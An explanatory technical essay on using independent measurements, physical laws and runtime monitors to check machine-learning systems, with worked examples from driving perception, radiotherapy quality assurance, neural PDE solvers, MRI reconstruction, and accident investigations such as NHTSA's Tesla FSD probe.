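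Damage to cameras and lidar together can do much more harm than tests of each alone suggest. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors that combine camera and lidar data on 16 types of damage. Losing some of the cameras or part of the lidar's echoes had little effect, but the two losses together substantially reduced the scores. Fog made little difference at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but caused a sharp drop at 50 metres, which tests in moderate fog alone would have missed. Scores on clean data did not predict robustness either. The detector with the best clean score, 74.0, kept 62% of it on average, while one with 72.9 kept 67%.

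The network's design affects how far damage spreads. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed one detector's weakness to the way it mixed camera and lidar features early and gave them equal importance. A more robust detector processed each sensor's data in a separate branch and exchanged little information between branches. Damage may also affect only part of a sensor's view, as when a water drop lands on a lens. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a network to estimate the reliability of each region and give less weight to damaged ones. They trained it on simulated faults, so its estimates may be less reliable for faults that the simulation leaves out.

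Separate detectors keep disagreements visible, but the system still has to resolve them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car failed to do so before it killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar first classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar then alternated between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the system never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensors particularly poor, and say that better methods are now in use but that nobody knows how to guarantee their behaviour.

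### Can engineers multiply the failure rates?

If a car's two perception subsystems fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer cases than testing them together. Suppose each fails in one case in 10,000, so that both fail in one case in 100 million. Demonstrating the joint rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 300 million cases without a joint failure, while demonstrating the individual rates would take only about 30,000 failure-free cases each. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has used this argument for a design in which one subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar.

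Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply failure probabilities in this way. They argue, as Butler and Finelli did, that nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent. They add that developers seem to keep finding rare cases that are hard for every method as they collect more data.

Testing whether two subsystems fail independently takes as many cases as testing their joint failure rate directly. The joint rate is as low as the product of the individual rates only if the second subsystem fails in no more than one in 10,000 of the cases where the first one fails. Confirming this requires about 30,000 failures of the first subsystem, with the second correct every time. Since the first fails once in 10,000 cases, collecting those failures takes 300 million cases. Small departures from independence also matter. If the second subsystem fails in 1% of the first one's failures,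 the joint failure rate is one in a million, 100 times the product.

Multiplying two subsystems' failure rates to estimate how often both fail is more plausible when they use different sensors than when two networks read the same image. But the subsystems may still share power, computers, a dirty windscreen or training labels, since annotators often label camera and lidar recordings together. Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by testing in conditions where the first subsystem often fails, such as fog or low sun, and counting how often the second also fails. This gives a useful estimate of joint failure in known conditions, but not in conditions that nobody thought to test.

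### The case for cameras alone

Some developers reject extra sensors. Tesla stopped using radar in its driver-assistance software in 2021. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution.

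A second sensor can make an estimate worse. If a camera's distance error has a variance of 1, a radar's has a variance of 9, and the errors are independent, the plain average of their distance estimates has an error variance of 2.5. Giving the camera 90% of the weight reduces this to 0.9, slightly better than the camera alone. So an extra sensor does harm only if the system weights it wrongly. However, the right weights change with the weather, and the system has to recognise which sensor has become unreliable. Radar can also detect ghost objects, and the car brakes unnecessarily if it treats them as real. But if it learns to ignore the radar whenever the camera detects nothing, the radar no longer helps in fog.

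Extra sensors also cost money and need power, cleaning, calibration and their own training data. Poor calibration can make a model perform much worse. In tests by Essl and colleagues at the highest severity, BEVFusion's score fell from 0.703 to 0.424 when the cameras and lidar were misaligned, and to 0.468 when their data were out of sync. A camera-only car avoids both faults because it has no lidar, but its cameras must still be aligned with each other. A cheaper set of sensors also makes it easier to equip many cars and collect more driving data.

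The comparison with human drivers is weaker. It suggests that vision can be enough in conditions where people drive safely, but people crash in fog and glare. Bloomfield and Rushby also report a widely accepted target for self-driving cars of 100 or even 1,000 times the safety of human drivers. A camera-only car could still be safe if it slowed down or stopped whenever it couldn't see well enough. To do that, it has to detect camera failures using only images from those same cameras, and US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's software does so in time.

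## What can a physical measurement or a physical law check?

A car usually needs a trained network to interpret the signals from an extra radar or lidar. In some applications, engineers can measure the predicted quantity directly, without a second network. If a model predicts that a beam will deliver 2 grays of radiation to a certain point (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose), a detector there can measure the actual dose. Where measurement is impractical, engineers may still be able to test whether the prediction obeys a known physical law. For example, if a simulated pipe takes in 5 kilograms of water per second, releases 4 and can't store the rest, the simulation is wrong because it violates conservation of mass, but engineers can't tell from this check alone which number to correct.

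In the earlier example of scans with a faint shadow, a tissue sample adds information that the images lack, because its result depends on the disease but not on the scanner. A physical law adds no new observation of the patient, but it does add an equation that physicists have established by other experiments and that may be absent from both the model's input and its training data. The law can rule out a prediction that violates it, but it can't determine which of two predictions is correct if both obey it.

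### The error budget of a measurement

Measurements can be wrong too, but a laboratory can examine the sources of error one at a time. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a reference standard whose value is known more accurately, which is different from calibrating a model's confidence. In Britain, UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023) advises testing and calibration laboratories on how to evaluate and report the remaining uncertainty.

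The table shows an invented error budget for a radiation detector. The arithmetic comes from ISOBudgets' *How to Calculate Calibration Uncertainty*, which first converts each source of error to a standard uncertainty, comparable to a standard deviation.

| Source of error | What the laboratory knows | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Certificate states ±1.0% at about 95% confidence | 0.50% |
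| Display | Shows steps of 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Repeatability | Nine readings with a standard deviation of 0.9% | 0.30% |
| Detector position | Tests with small displacements | 0.60% |

The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties, 0.84%. Doubling it gives a range of ±1.7% at about 95% confidence. If the plan predicts 2.00 grays and the detector measures 2.08, the 4% difference is too large for measurement error to explain. A reading of 2.02 would be compatible with the plan. Adding the squares assumes that the errors are independent, just as multiplying failure rates assumes that the failures are independent.

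An instrument's calibration is also valid only for conditions like those in which the laboratory tested it. *In-vivo dosimetry using electronic portal imaging in online-adaptive radiotherapy for rectal cancer* lists several corrections to the signal of a flat-panel radiation detector, including those for dead pixels and differences in pixel sensitivity. A mistake in one of these corrections can make a good treatment look wrong or hide a bad one.

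### Checking a radiotherapy plan

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, and planning software calculates how the machine should aim and shape its beams. Machine-learning tools can now draw these outlines, called contours, or produce the whole plan. Hospitals check plans mainly by recalculating the dose with a separate program and by using a detector to measure what the machine delivers, either to a test object called a phantom or during treatment.

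Comparing two dose distributions point by point would be too strict near the edge of a beam, where the dose changes steeply and a shift of one millimetre can cause a large difference. The gamma index therefore combines the difference in dose with the distance to a matching dose:

$$\gamma(r_m) = \min_{r_c}\sqrt{\frac{|r_c-r_m|^2}{\Delta d^2}+\frac{\left(D_c(r_c)-D_m(r_m)\right)^2}{\Delta D^2}}$$

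Here $D_m$ is the measured dose at position $r_m$, $D_c$ is the planned dose at a nearby position $r_c$, and $\Delta d$ and $\Delta D$ are the permitted distance and dose difference. A point passes if its gamma is below 1.

Suppose the planned dose is 4% too high at the detector's position but only 1% too high 2 millimetres away. If these are the only two positions compared, the result depends on the criterion:

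| Permitted difference | Gamma at the same position | Gamma 2 mm away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 3 mm | 1.33 | 0.75 | Pass |
| 2% and 2 mm | 2.00 | 1.12 | Fail |
| 2% and 1 mm | 2.00 | 2.06 | Fail |

The gamma pass rate is the share of points that pass the gamma test. In *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, an AI-made plan could be used only after a separate dose calculation reached a pass rate above 95% at tolerances of 3% and 3 millimetres. The action level for detector measurements during treatment was 90%.

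Pass rates are often very high. *Evaluating the Implementation of fan-beam CT-guided online adaptive re-planning* reports averages of 99.55% for the separate calculation and 99.24% for the detector over 278 treatment sessions for cervical cancer. High pass rates can mean that the plans are good or that the test is lenient. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that one hospital's gamma criteria detected hardly any plan errors, while measuring the dose at single points was much more sensitive. It warns that a checking programme that never fails a plan may be unable to detect errors.

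### How much can a second calculation share with the first?

A stricter test is useful only if the checking program is accurate enough, because its own errors also cause alarms. *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient‐specific quality assurance* (Hoffmann, Linaa and Møller, 2025) recalculated the plans of 100 patients with two programs. Mobius3D uses a faster approximation, while SciMoCa uses a Monte Carlo method, which simulates the paths of many individual particles. The loose limits required 90% of points to pass at 3% and 3 millimetres and the average tumour dose to agree within 4.5%. The strict limits required 95% of points to pass at 2% and 2 millimetres and the average tumour dose to agree within 1.5%.

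| Checking program | Limits | Plans that failed at least one limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mobius3D | Loose | 18% |
| Mobius3D | Strict | 87% |
| SciMoCa, generic beam model | Strict | 30% |
| SciMoCa, beam model fitted to the hospital's machines | Strict | 20% |

If it used Mobius3D with the strict limits, the hospital would have to investigate almost every plan. But these percentages measure how often the programs disagreed, and Hoffmann and colleagues didn't know the true dose in each patient.

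The fitted beam model caused fewer alarms, but the vendor had fitted it to largely the same measurements used to set up the planning software. If one of those shared measurements was wrong, both programs could calculate the same wrong dose. The generic model came from pooled data, which reduces this risk, but one of its three beam types matched the hospital's machines poorly.

Detectors and second calculations find different errors. All the plans with modulated beams, whose intensity varies across the field, had already passed a detector check. Hoffmann and colleagues traced SciMoCa's remaining disagreements to how the planning system represented the density of the patient's tissues, which a measurement without the patient can't test. *Highly efficient and sensitive patient-specific quality assurance for spot-scanned proton therapy* reports that a Monte Carlo check found calculation problems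 that phantom measurements would have missed.

The two checks can contradict each other. *Stereotactic body radiotherapy to the left lung in right lateral decubitus* describes a lung treatment for which Mobius3D gave a gamma pass rate below 1% inside the tumour. The hospital then delivered the plan to a detector array, where 98.6% of points passed. Its physicists attributed the disagreement to differences in how the two programs handled varying tissue density and the metal leaves that shape the beam. The measurement is good evidence that the machine could deliver the plan, but weaker evidence about the dose in the lung, because the array contains no lung tissue.

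An outside laboratory can bring its own phantom and detectors, so its check shares less equipment with the hospital. Between 2001 and 2011, American auditors mailed a head-and-neck phantom to hundreds of institutions. According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, 82% of 1,139 irradiations met generous limits of 7% for dose and 4 millimetres for distance, but only 69% would have passed with a dose limit of 5%.

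### A perfect dose to the wrong target

Both kinds of dose check compare the treatment with the plan, so the two can match perfectly even if the plan aims at the wrong volume. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied this hazard in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, using software that automatically contours and plans prostate treatments. They generated 20 plans and, in five of them, deliberately entered a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both.

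The plans with wrong margins met their dose goals on the target the software received. The table shows the median dose, in grays, that covered at least 98% of each region.

| Region | Required | On the wrong target | On the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Pelvic nodes | 44.65 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

Five physicists reviewed the plans without knowing the purpose of the study. They found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms. Two never commented on the margins. The other three found every wrong margin but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct ones. These percentages are rough because there were only five reviewers, all from one institution. Court and colleagues propose remedies including default margins and an alert when a user changes them.

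Wrong contours create the same problem, and checking them still relies heavily on people, according to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*. People may not be independent of the software either. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* cites observations that experts' pelvic contours differ less when they start from an AI's contours than when they draw their own. This could be partly because the AI's contours are good, but it also suggests that experts tend to follow them.

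### Testing a simulator with its own equation

Engineers use differential equations to simulate airflow, heat or the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. Solving them can take a long time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. They can check a prediction by inserting it into the equation. For the equation $du/dt = -u$, a prediction $\hat u$ has the residual

$$R = \frac{d\hat u}{dt} + \hat u.$$

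The exact solution has a residual of zero at all times, and calculating the residual doesn't require knowing that solution.

A small residual does not guarantee a small error. Suppose the true solution starts at zero and stays there. A network also starts at zero, but its prediction has a constant residual of 0.001. The error at time 10 depends on the equation:

| Equation | Error at time 10 |
|---|---|
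| $du/dt = -u$ | 0.001 |
| $du/dt = u$ | 22 |

The first equation damps errors, while the second amplifies them. To bound the error, an engineer needs a stability estimate for the particular equation. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) gives the general form

$$\text{error bound} = C_r\varepsilon_r + C_b\delta_b + C_0\delta_0,$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ bounds the residual, $\delta_b$ the error at the edges of the simulated region and $\delta_0$ the error at the start. In the example, $C_r$ is about 1 for the first equation and 22,000 for the second. The last term matters because $\hat u = e^t$ has no residual at all in the second equation but is the wrong solution if the true value starts at zero.

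For some equations, the residual is much more closely related to the error. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) proves that, for a type of equation that describes steady heat flow, a suitable measure of the residual equals the error in the solution's gradient.

The residual can also be large between the points where it is calculated. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, construct a function that is zero at every test point and rises to 1 between them. The correct solution is zero everywhere, so the measured residual is zero but the largest error is 1. Adding evenly spaced points doesn't help if the function rises more steeply each time. The paper proves that limiting the steepness rules out this failure, and uses verification software to bound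 the residual over the whole region.

### What calibrated residuals guarantee

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, combine residuals with conformal prediction. They run a network on many starting conditions, calculate the residuals and set a threshold $q$ at the appropriate rank. No solved examples are necessary, because the correct residual is always zero. If the residual $R$ of a new prediction is exchangeable with those used for calibration, then

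$$P(|R| \le q) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee covers the size of the residual, not the distance between the prediction and the true solution, as Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge. In their fluid-flow test, the network's error rose about 35-fold, from 0.000107 to 0.0037, when they changed the range of starting conditions, but coverage stayed at about 95%. Coverage can stay the same while error rises because the threshold comes from the network's own residuals. If an engineer recalibrates under new conditions where all the residuals are larger, the threshold rises with them.

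A 95% threshold rejects about 5% of predictions however accurate the network is. This helps find the worst predictions, but an engineer needs a separate error limit to decide whether the rest are good enough. Gopakumar and colleagues leave boundary conditions out of their main experiments but show how to calibrate them separately.

The equation itself may be wrong. One of their tests uses plasma equations that assume perfect conductivity and no viscosity. The network learned from a numerical solver for these equations, and the residual checks whether its predictions satisfy them. If a real plasma behaves differently, the training data and the check contain the same error, and only a measurement of the plasma could reveal it.

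### Comparing an image with the raw scanner data

An MRI scanner records signals, and software reconstructs an image from them. To shorten the scan, hospitals can collect fewer signals and use a neural network to fill in what is missing. The network may then add a realistic detail that isn't in the patient. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that many of the best models in a reconstruction contest did this, sometimes making abnormal structures look normal. A common image-quality score did not detect the problem.

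A more physical check is to calculate from the reconstructed image the signals the scanner would have recorded, and compare them with the actual signals. The image is wrong if they differ by more than the noise, but it may still be wrong if they match.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the instrument measures their sum, which is 10. The reconstructions (7, 3) and (2, 8) both match this measurement exactly. If (7, 3) is correct, a network that outputs (2, 8) has moved 5 units of brightness from one pixel to the other, but the check finds no error. The instrument cannot detect any change that adds as much to one pixel as it removes from the other.

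Noise can also hide small differences between the signals from two images. Suppose the instrument counts the first pixel slightly more, measuring $1.01a + b$. The two images then give 10.07 and 10.02. With noise of up to 0.1, a reading of 10.05 fits both. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. If a reconstruction matches the data to within noise of size $\epsilon$, an invented detail can change the noise-free signals by at most $2\epsilon$.

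Measurements also limit the size of the invented detail. If a reconstruction is realistic and fits the measurements, its error can't exceed the largest difference between any two realistic images that fit them. In the two-pixel example, brightness can't be negative, so the possible images range from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and neither pixel can be wrong by more than 10.

Better software can't eliminate the remaining uncertainty. Iagaru and colleagues prove that any method that fits the data and gives nearly the same answer each time will invent details for some possible objects, and these details can be up to almost half the size of the spread. Reducing the spread requires a different measurement or justified knowledge that rules out some of the images. In practice, researchers estimate the spread from a finite collection of images, which can make it look too small if, for example, the collection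 lacks a rare abnormality.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of an accelerated MRI product in which 94.5% of cases had good or fair image quality, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans of the same patients, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that these areas contained no lesions.

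### Choosing where to measure

A further measurement helps most when its result would differ between the remaining possibilities. Measuring either pixel alone can distinguish (7, 3) from (2, 8), but measuring their sum again can't, even with a much better instrument.

Detectors also cover only part of a treatment. *Clinical Workflow of Spine Stereotactic Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery* describes a phantom containing 977 radiation detectors with a combined volume of only about 3 cubic centimetres. The analysis excludes regions that receive less than 30% of a reference dose. This focuses the test on the area around the tumour, so it could miss a small error in the dose to a distant organ.

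A measurement can also come too late. *Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program* found that checks during treatment revealed the most frequent problems, with 21.2% of plans failing at least one recalculation based on new scans. Causes included poor positioning and changes in the patient's anatomy, which no check before treatment could have measured. Some results arrive only after a session, so staff have little opportunity to make corrections when a treatment has only a few sessions rather than thirty.

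Measurement before treatment takes staff and machine time, and is often too slow when a hospital adapts the plan while the patient waits. *A feasibility study of deep learning prediction model for VMAT patient-specific QA* proposes training a model to predict the gamma pass rate instead of measuring it. This could save time on routine plans, but the prediction involves no new measurement and may fail on plans unlike those in the training data.

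Simulations have a similar trade-off. Gopakumar and colleagues propose running the full solver when a prediction is rejected. In one of their plasma applications, the solver is about a million times slower than the network. If the check rejects 10% of cases, running the solver on them reduces the overall speed-up from about a million-fold to about tenfold.

*Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* proposes using a second dose calculation to choose which plans to measure when a hospital can't measure them all. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans have a serious dose error and staff have time for 100 measurements. Measuring 100 plans at random would find two of the errors on average. If the 80 plans on which the two calculations disagree most include 13 of the errors, measuring those 80 would find all 13. The other seven might be errors that both calculations make.

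The hospital could use its last 20 measurements each year on a random sample of the remaining plans. These would rarely find an error, but they are the only ones that show how often the second calculation misses one. After five years and 100 random measurements without a failure, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the plans it didn't select have a serious error that the detector can find.

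## What do investigations of real failures show?

Accident investigators start with a system that has already failed and work out which parts of it failed together. They have no random sample, so they cannot estimate how often checks miss an error, as a hospital can by measuring a random sample of radiotherapy plans. The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving is especially relevant because it concerns a monitor, the software that should detect when the car's cameras can no longer see well enough.

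### Tesla's camera-only system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Teslas with FSD engaged had crashed four times after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes in total, with no further deaths.

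In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA defined the alleged defect broadly, as a failure of FSD as a whole to detect reduced visibility or respond to it properly. The 2026 documents narrow it to a failure of the driving software's monitor, the "degradation detection system", to notice the problem and warn the driver.

The monitor dates from mid-2021, when Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, Tesla developed the monitor as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. Tesla therefore removed radar, which fog hardly affects, and added a check on the cameras.

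In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. An alert that late is almost useless, because a driver at 70 miles per hour who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road travels about 117 metres before stopping. To stop in time, the driver would need the alert at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed.

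Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with a missing or late warning. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The model and its monitor therefore failed in the same crashes, and poor visibility is a plausible cause of both failures. However, NHTSA describes these findings as concerns raised by the available data and has not published an analysis of each failure's cause.

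### The update and the photon-counting claim

The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its mandatory report of the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not say that the report prompted the update.

Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update may have affected three of them if the cars had had it. An earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time, so the update might not have prevented even those three. Tesla's conclusion also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. But one third is not the updated detector's success rate, because the sample includes only crashes that happened with the older software. The update could perform much better across all episodes of poor visibility, or it could have introduced new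 errors that these nine cases don't reveal.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD, whether or not they have failed. In the document that opened this phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA expressed concern about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also listed six more incidents to analyse, calling them potentially related. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

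On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software reads the camera sensor's raw brightness values instead of a processed picture. Raw values can preserve contrast that processing would lose, though they can't recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated. If the claim is right, photon counting removes one common cause of failure, which is better than detecting it. But Tesla's claim covers only glare, and some of the crashes happened in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

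### What NHTSA wants to know about the monitor

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several are the questions an engineer would ask to find out how independent the monitor is. For two versions of the detector, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA wants to know:

- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust
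- how often the detector was right and wrong, including how many degraded scenes it missed
- what threshold triggers it, and whether Tesla changed that threshold because of photon counting

These questions strongly suggest that both versions are trained classifiers, and their names suggest that they use camera images. If so, the detector shares its input with the driving software and may have the same gaps in its training data. The question about photon counting matters because a new way of processing the camera signal could be a distribution shift for a detector trained on older images.

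NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it had observed. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays or suppresses some correct ones. Another request concerns a 2024 change in which Tesla switched the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking elsewhere could miss the alert even if the detector works perfectly.

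The driver is the last safeguard, but is not independent of the monitor. A driver who expects a warning when the cameras are impaired may take no warning as a sign that they are working, and so be less likely to intervene when the monitor has failed. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the problem or of their responsibility to intervene. It asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In an earlier message, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, had cited a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

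### "Radar Saves Us"

In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla for the test records, safety assessments and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted during the first phase. The agency considers the document relevant to design changes in the detector and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That is possible, but Electrek also says it doesn't know what the document contains. An engineer might have written it to propose an idea that later tests did not support. The test records would be much better evidence than the title, especially if they show whether radar detected obstacles when the cameras and the degradation detector both failed.

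At Tesla's request, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 6 August 2026). The remaining answers, including those on the detector's training data, were still due on 12 August.

Even complete answers may not become public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) sought permanent confidentiality for the marked parts of its first response, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. Two later filings with the same title made similar requests for data on 22 reported incidents (2025) and on eight more (2026). NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of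 it. Outsiders may therefore never learn how the detector works or what it shares with the driving software.

According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. It does not mean that NHTSA has found FSD defective, and none of these documents contains such a finding.

### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft before its return at the end of a lease. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2010.

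The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which it meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, fixing both at similar angles typical of cruising.

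The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed protection, which should have limited the angle of attack. Only the third sensor registered the rising angle. The flight computers relied on the two readings that agreed, so the one correct reading could not activate the protection. The two lidars in the exhaust example outvoted a correct sensor in the same way.

The working sensor must have triggered the stall warning that sounded, because the other sensors were frozen at a cruising angle, but it could not activate the stall protection by itself. The crew added thrust, but the aircraft's trim was set strongly nose-up and they lost control. The BEA blamed the decision to improvise the test at low altitude as well as the sensor failure.

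The sensors failed because of the same maintenance error, which separate wiring or computers would not have prevented. Comparing their angle-of-attack readings with airspeed might have exposed the fault. In level flight at constant weight, lift has to stay the same, and it is proportional to the square of the speed times a lift coefficient. Halving the speed therefore requires four times the coefficient. If the flaps can't supply all of that increase, the angle of attack has to rise, so two readings that stay constant while the aircraft slows down are suspicious even though they agree.

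### A pedestrian detected but not avoided

In the 2018 Uber accident described earlier, the test car's radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian several seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) why the car still hit the pedestrian.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's developers had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car travelled roughly 18 metres in that second.

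The car, a Volvo, had another channel in its built-in automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with this braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that the simpler system would probably have saved her life.

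Uber relied instead on a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Another sensor would have added little, because the car already had the information needed to avoid the crash. Tesla's cameras may have lacked that information because of poor visibility, a problem that needs a different remedy.

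### What accident reports leave out

NHTSA's file contains crashes, but not the occasions when a warning came in time and the driver took over. The missing cases make it impossible to calculate how often the monitor fails. Suppose a crash follows 1% of dangerous episodes without a timely warning, and never follows one with a timely warning. Two very different detectors could then produce the same file:

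| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episodes | 90,000 | 1,800 |
| Timely warnings | 99% | 50% |
| Episodes without one | 900 | 900 |
| Crashes | 9 | 9 |

Detector A misses one episode in 100 and detector B misses half, but investigators can't learn this from the crash files, because in both files the warning failed in every crash. Investigators can establish only that the failure is possible and, with good enough data, how it happened.

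Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's own figures of one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, and one per 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Both figures are for Teslas, but the roads and weather may differ because drivers choose when to use FSD.

An average over all miles can also hide a serious weakness in fog. If 1% of miles are in poor visibility and the collision rate there is 20 times the rate in good visibility, the overall rate is only 19% higher than the good-visibility rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so those figures alone can't be used to calculate the collision rate in poor visibility.

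The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) is examining whether Tesla submitted crash reports late; Tesla attributes their timing to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints as a basis for the engineering analysis. Drivers who avoid a crash may not know that a monitor should have warned them, so they may not complain.

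Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but the filings are redacted, so the public may not be able to learn much from them. FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly engaged in each crash. That does not establish that the system caused any of them or that visibility was poor.

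Engineers can measure the monitor's miss rate only if they record episodes of poor visibility whether or not a crash followed, and identify those episodes without relying on the monitor. They could equip a test fleet with radar or instruments that measure visibility, then count how often the monitor warned in time. The error counts that NHTSA requested from Tesla might also reveal the miss rate, unless annotators judged visibility from the same camera images and overlooked the same hazards as the detector.

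## How does an independent estimate become a safe action and a safety argument?

An accurate warning reduces risk only if the system can do something safer before the danger arrives. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) gives two examples: switching to an alternate system and restricting what the system may do. Engineers have to choose a response, decide how high the estimated risk must be to trigger it, and check whether there will be enough time for it. To claim that the whole system is safe enough to use, they also need an argument about how often the model, the monitor and the response will fail together.

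### How much time each response needs

A fallback is the safer behaviour that a system adopts when its main component is unreliable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a monitor warns that the software may have misidentified an object ahead. The stopping distance depends on the fallback:

| Response | Assumptions | Distance travelled before stopping |
|---|---|---|
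| Brake gently | Slows by 2 m/s each second | 100 m |
| Alert the driver, who brakes hard | 3 seconds to take over, then 8 m/s each second | 85 m |
| Switch to a simple controller that brakes hard | 0.2 seconds to switch, then 8 m/s each second | 29 m |

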